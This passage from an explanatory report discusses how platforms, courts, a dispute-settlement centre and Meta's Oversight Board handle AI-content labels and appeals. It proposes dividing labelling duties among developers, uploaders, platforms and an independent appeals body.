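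The result for misinformation was weaker than that average. When users complained that a platform had left misinformation up, the centre sided with them in only 96 of 310 reviewed cases, or 31%. This may mean that platforms handle misinformation better than other problems, but it may also mean that their rules are too narrow. The centre checks decisions against the platform's own policies, and if X doesn't require uploaders to declare AI use, an appeals body applying X's rules can't find that an uploader should have done so.

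The centre's decisions take 65 days on average and are not binding. If someone had complained about the Hungarian advertisements on the day they began, a ruling at that pace would have come on 26 April, 16 days after the last advertisement ran. In another case, a TikTok clip gave a newsreader discussing Russian missile strikes an artificial voice and matching lip movements. The centre decided in 2026 that the clip broke TikTok's AI rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

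The centre also excludes disputes about impersonation, so someone in Schuman's position might not get a hearing there. Its independence deserves some scrutiny because, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, it began with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board. Its results don't suggest favouritism, since it ruled against Meta's Instagram more often than any other platform in its figures on content left up.

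OCPL reports that people in China complain on Rednote and Weibo about AI flags on text they wrote themselves, and that some digital artists there livestream their work to prove that a person made it. Wrong flags also give honest creators a reason to use tools that defeat detection, which makes detection worse.

*Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations*, the Chinese law article that faulted the Labelling Measures for lacking rules on relief, also calls for clear principles on handling incorrect labels and for limits on how far a labelling breach should expand liability in other disputes. Courts have supplied part of an answer. The National Law Review reports that in a case the Beijing Internet Court published as an example, a platform that used an algorithm to detect and remove AI-generated content had to give a reasonable explanation, particularly where it would be unreasonable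 to expect the user to prove how they made the work. This helps someone who wrote a post in one sitting and has no drafts to show. But the case concerned removal, so there is some doubt about whether the same requirement applies to a notice that only marks content as "suspected".

American creators have no general legal right to an explanation or an independent hearing when a platform labels their work. They can use the platform's own tools, such as YouTube's option to remove some automatic labels. A creator could also try to sue for defamation, arguing that the label is the platform's own false statement, but would have to prove fault and damage to their reputation, which is a lot of effort to contest a short label.

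Meta's users can also appeal to the Oversight Board, wherever they live. According to WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, the Board can overturn decisions on individual posts, but Meta may reject its policy recommendations. The Board accepts few cases, and its Haifa decision came about nine months after the post. It never ruled on the Magyar video because the uploader deleted the post, which ended the case in May, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026). An uploader can therefore prevent a ruling that might have guided similar cases.

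### Dividing the work

No single party knows enough to decide alone, so the most defensible arrangement divides the decision. Developers mark every file, uploaders declare realistic AI content and its purpose, platforms decide on the visible label, and an independent body hears appeals from uploaders and viewers. Each step then produces evidence that someone else can use to check the next. If an uploader denies using AI but the file carries a valid mark, the platform has reason to look more closely. If the platform labels a real recording, the witness who made it can take the original file to the independent body.

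This could work within minutes for a fake flood scene made with a commercial generator. The European experience suggests that the appeals body would need the power to make binding decisions, access to the content and a much faster procedure for elections and emergencies. Viewers' notes could add facts the platform lacks, as long as a draft note never triggers a penalty by itself.

Some mistakes would remain. If someone runs a model at home that doesn't mark its output and lies to the platform, the platform has only a classifier and the context to judge by. A platform under pressure to act quickly will still label some satire as deception, and an appeal will correct the label only after people have stopped talking about the subject. Viewers who believe a fake have no reason to appeal against a missing label. If the state controls the appeals body, a clip that flatters the state may pass every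 stage unchallenged.

The arrangement would also not address most visual deception. In Chrysidis and colleagues' sample, 60% of the misleading images and 76% of the misleading videos were authentic material in a false context, while 16% and 13% were AI-generated. The AI share is rising, and the sample covers only posts on X that somebody had challenged. The old flood photograph belongs to the largest group, and developer marks, uploader declarations and AI labels would not identify it as misleading. A viewer who remembers the original flood is the person most likely to notice the false caption.
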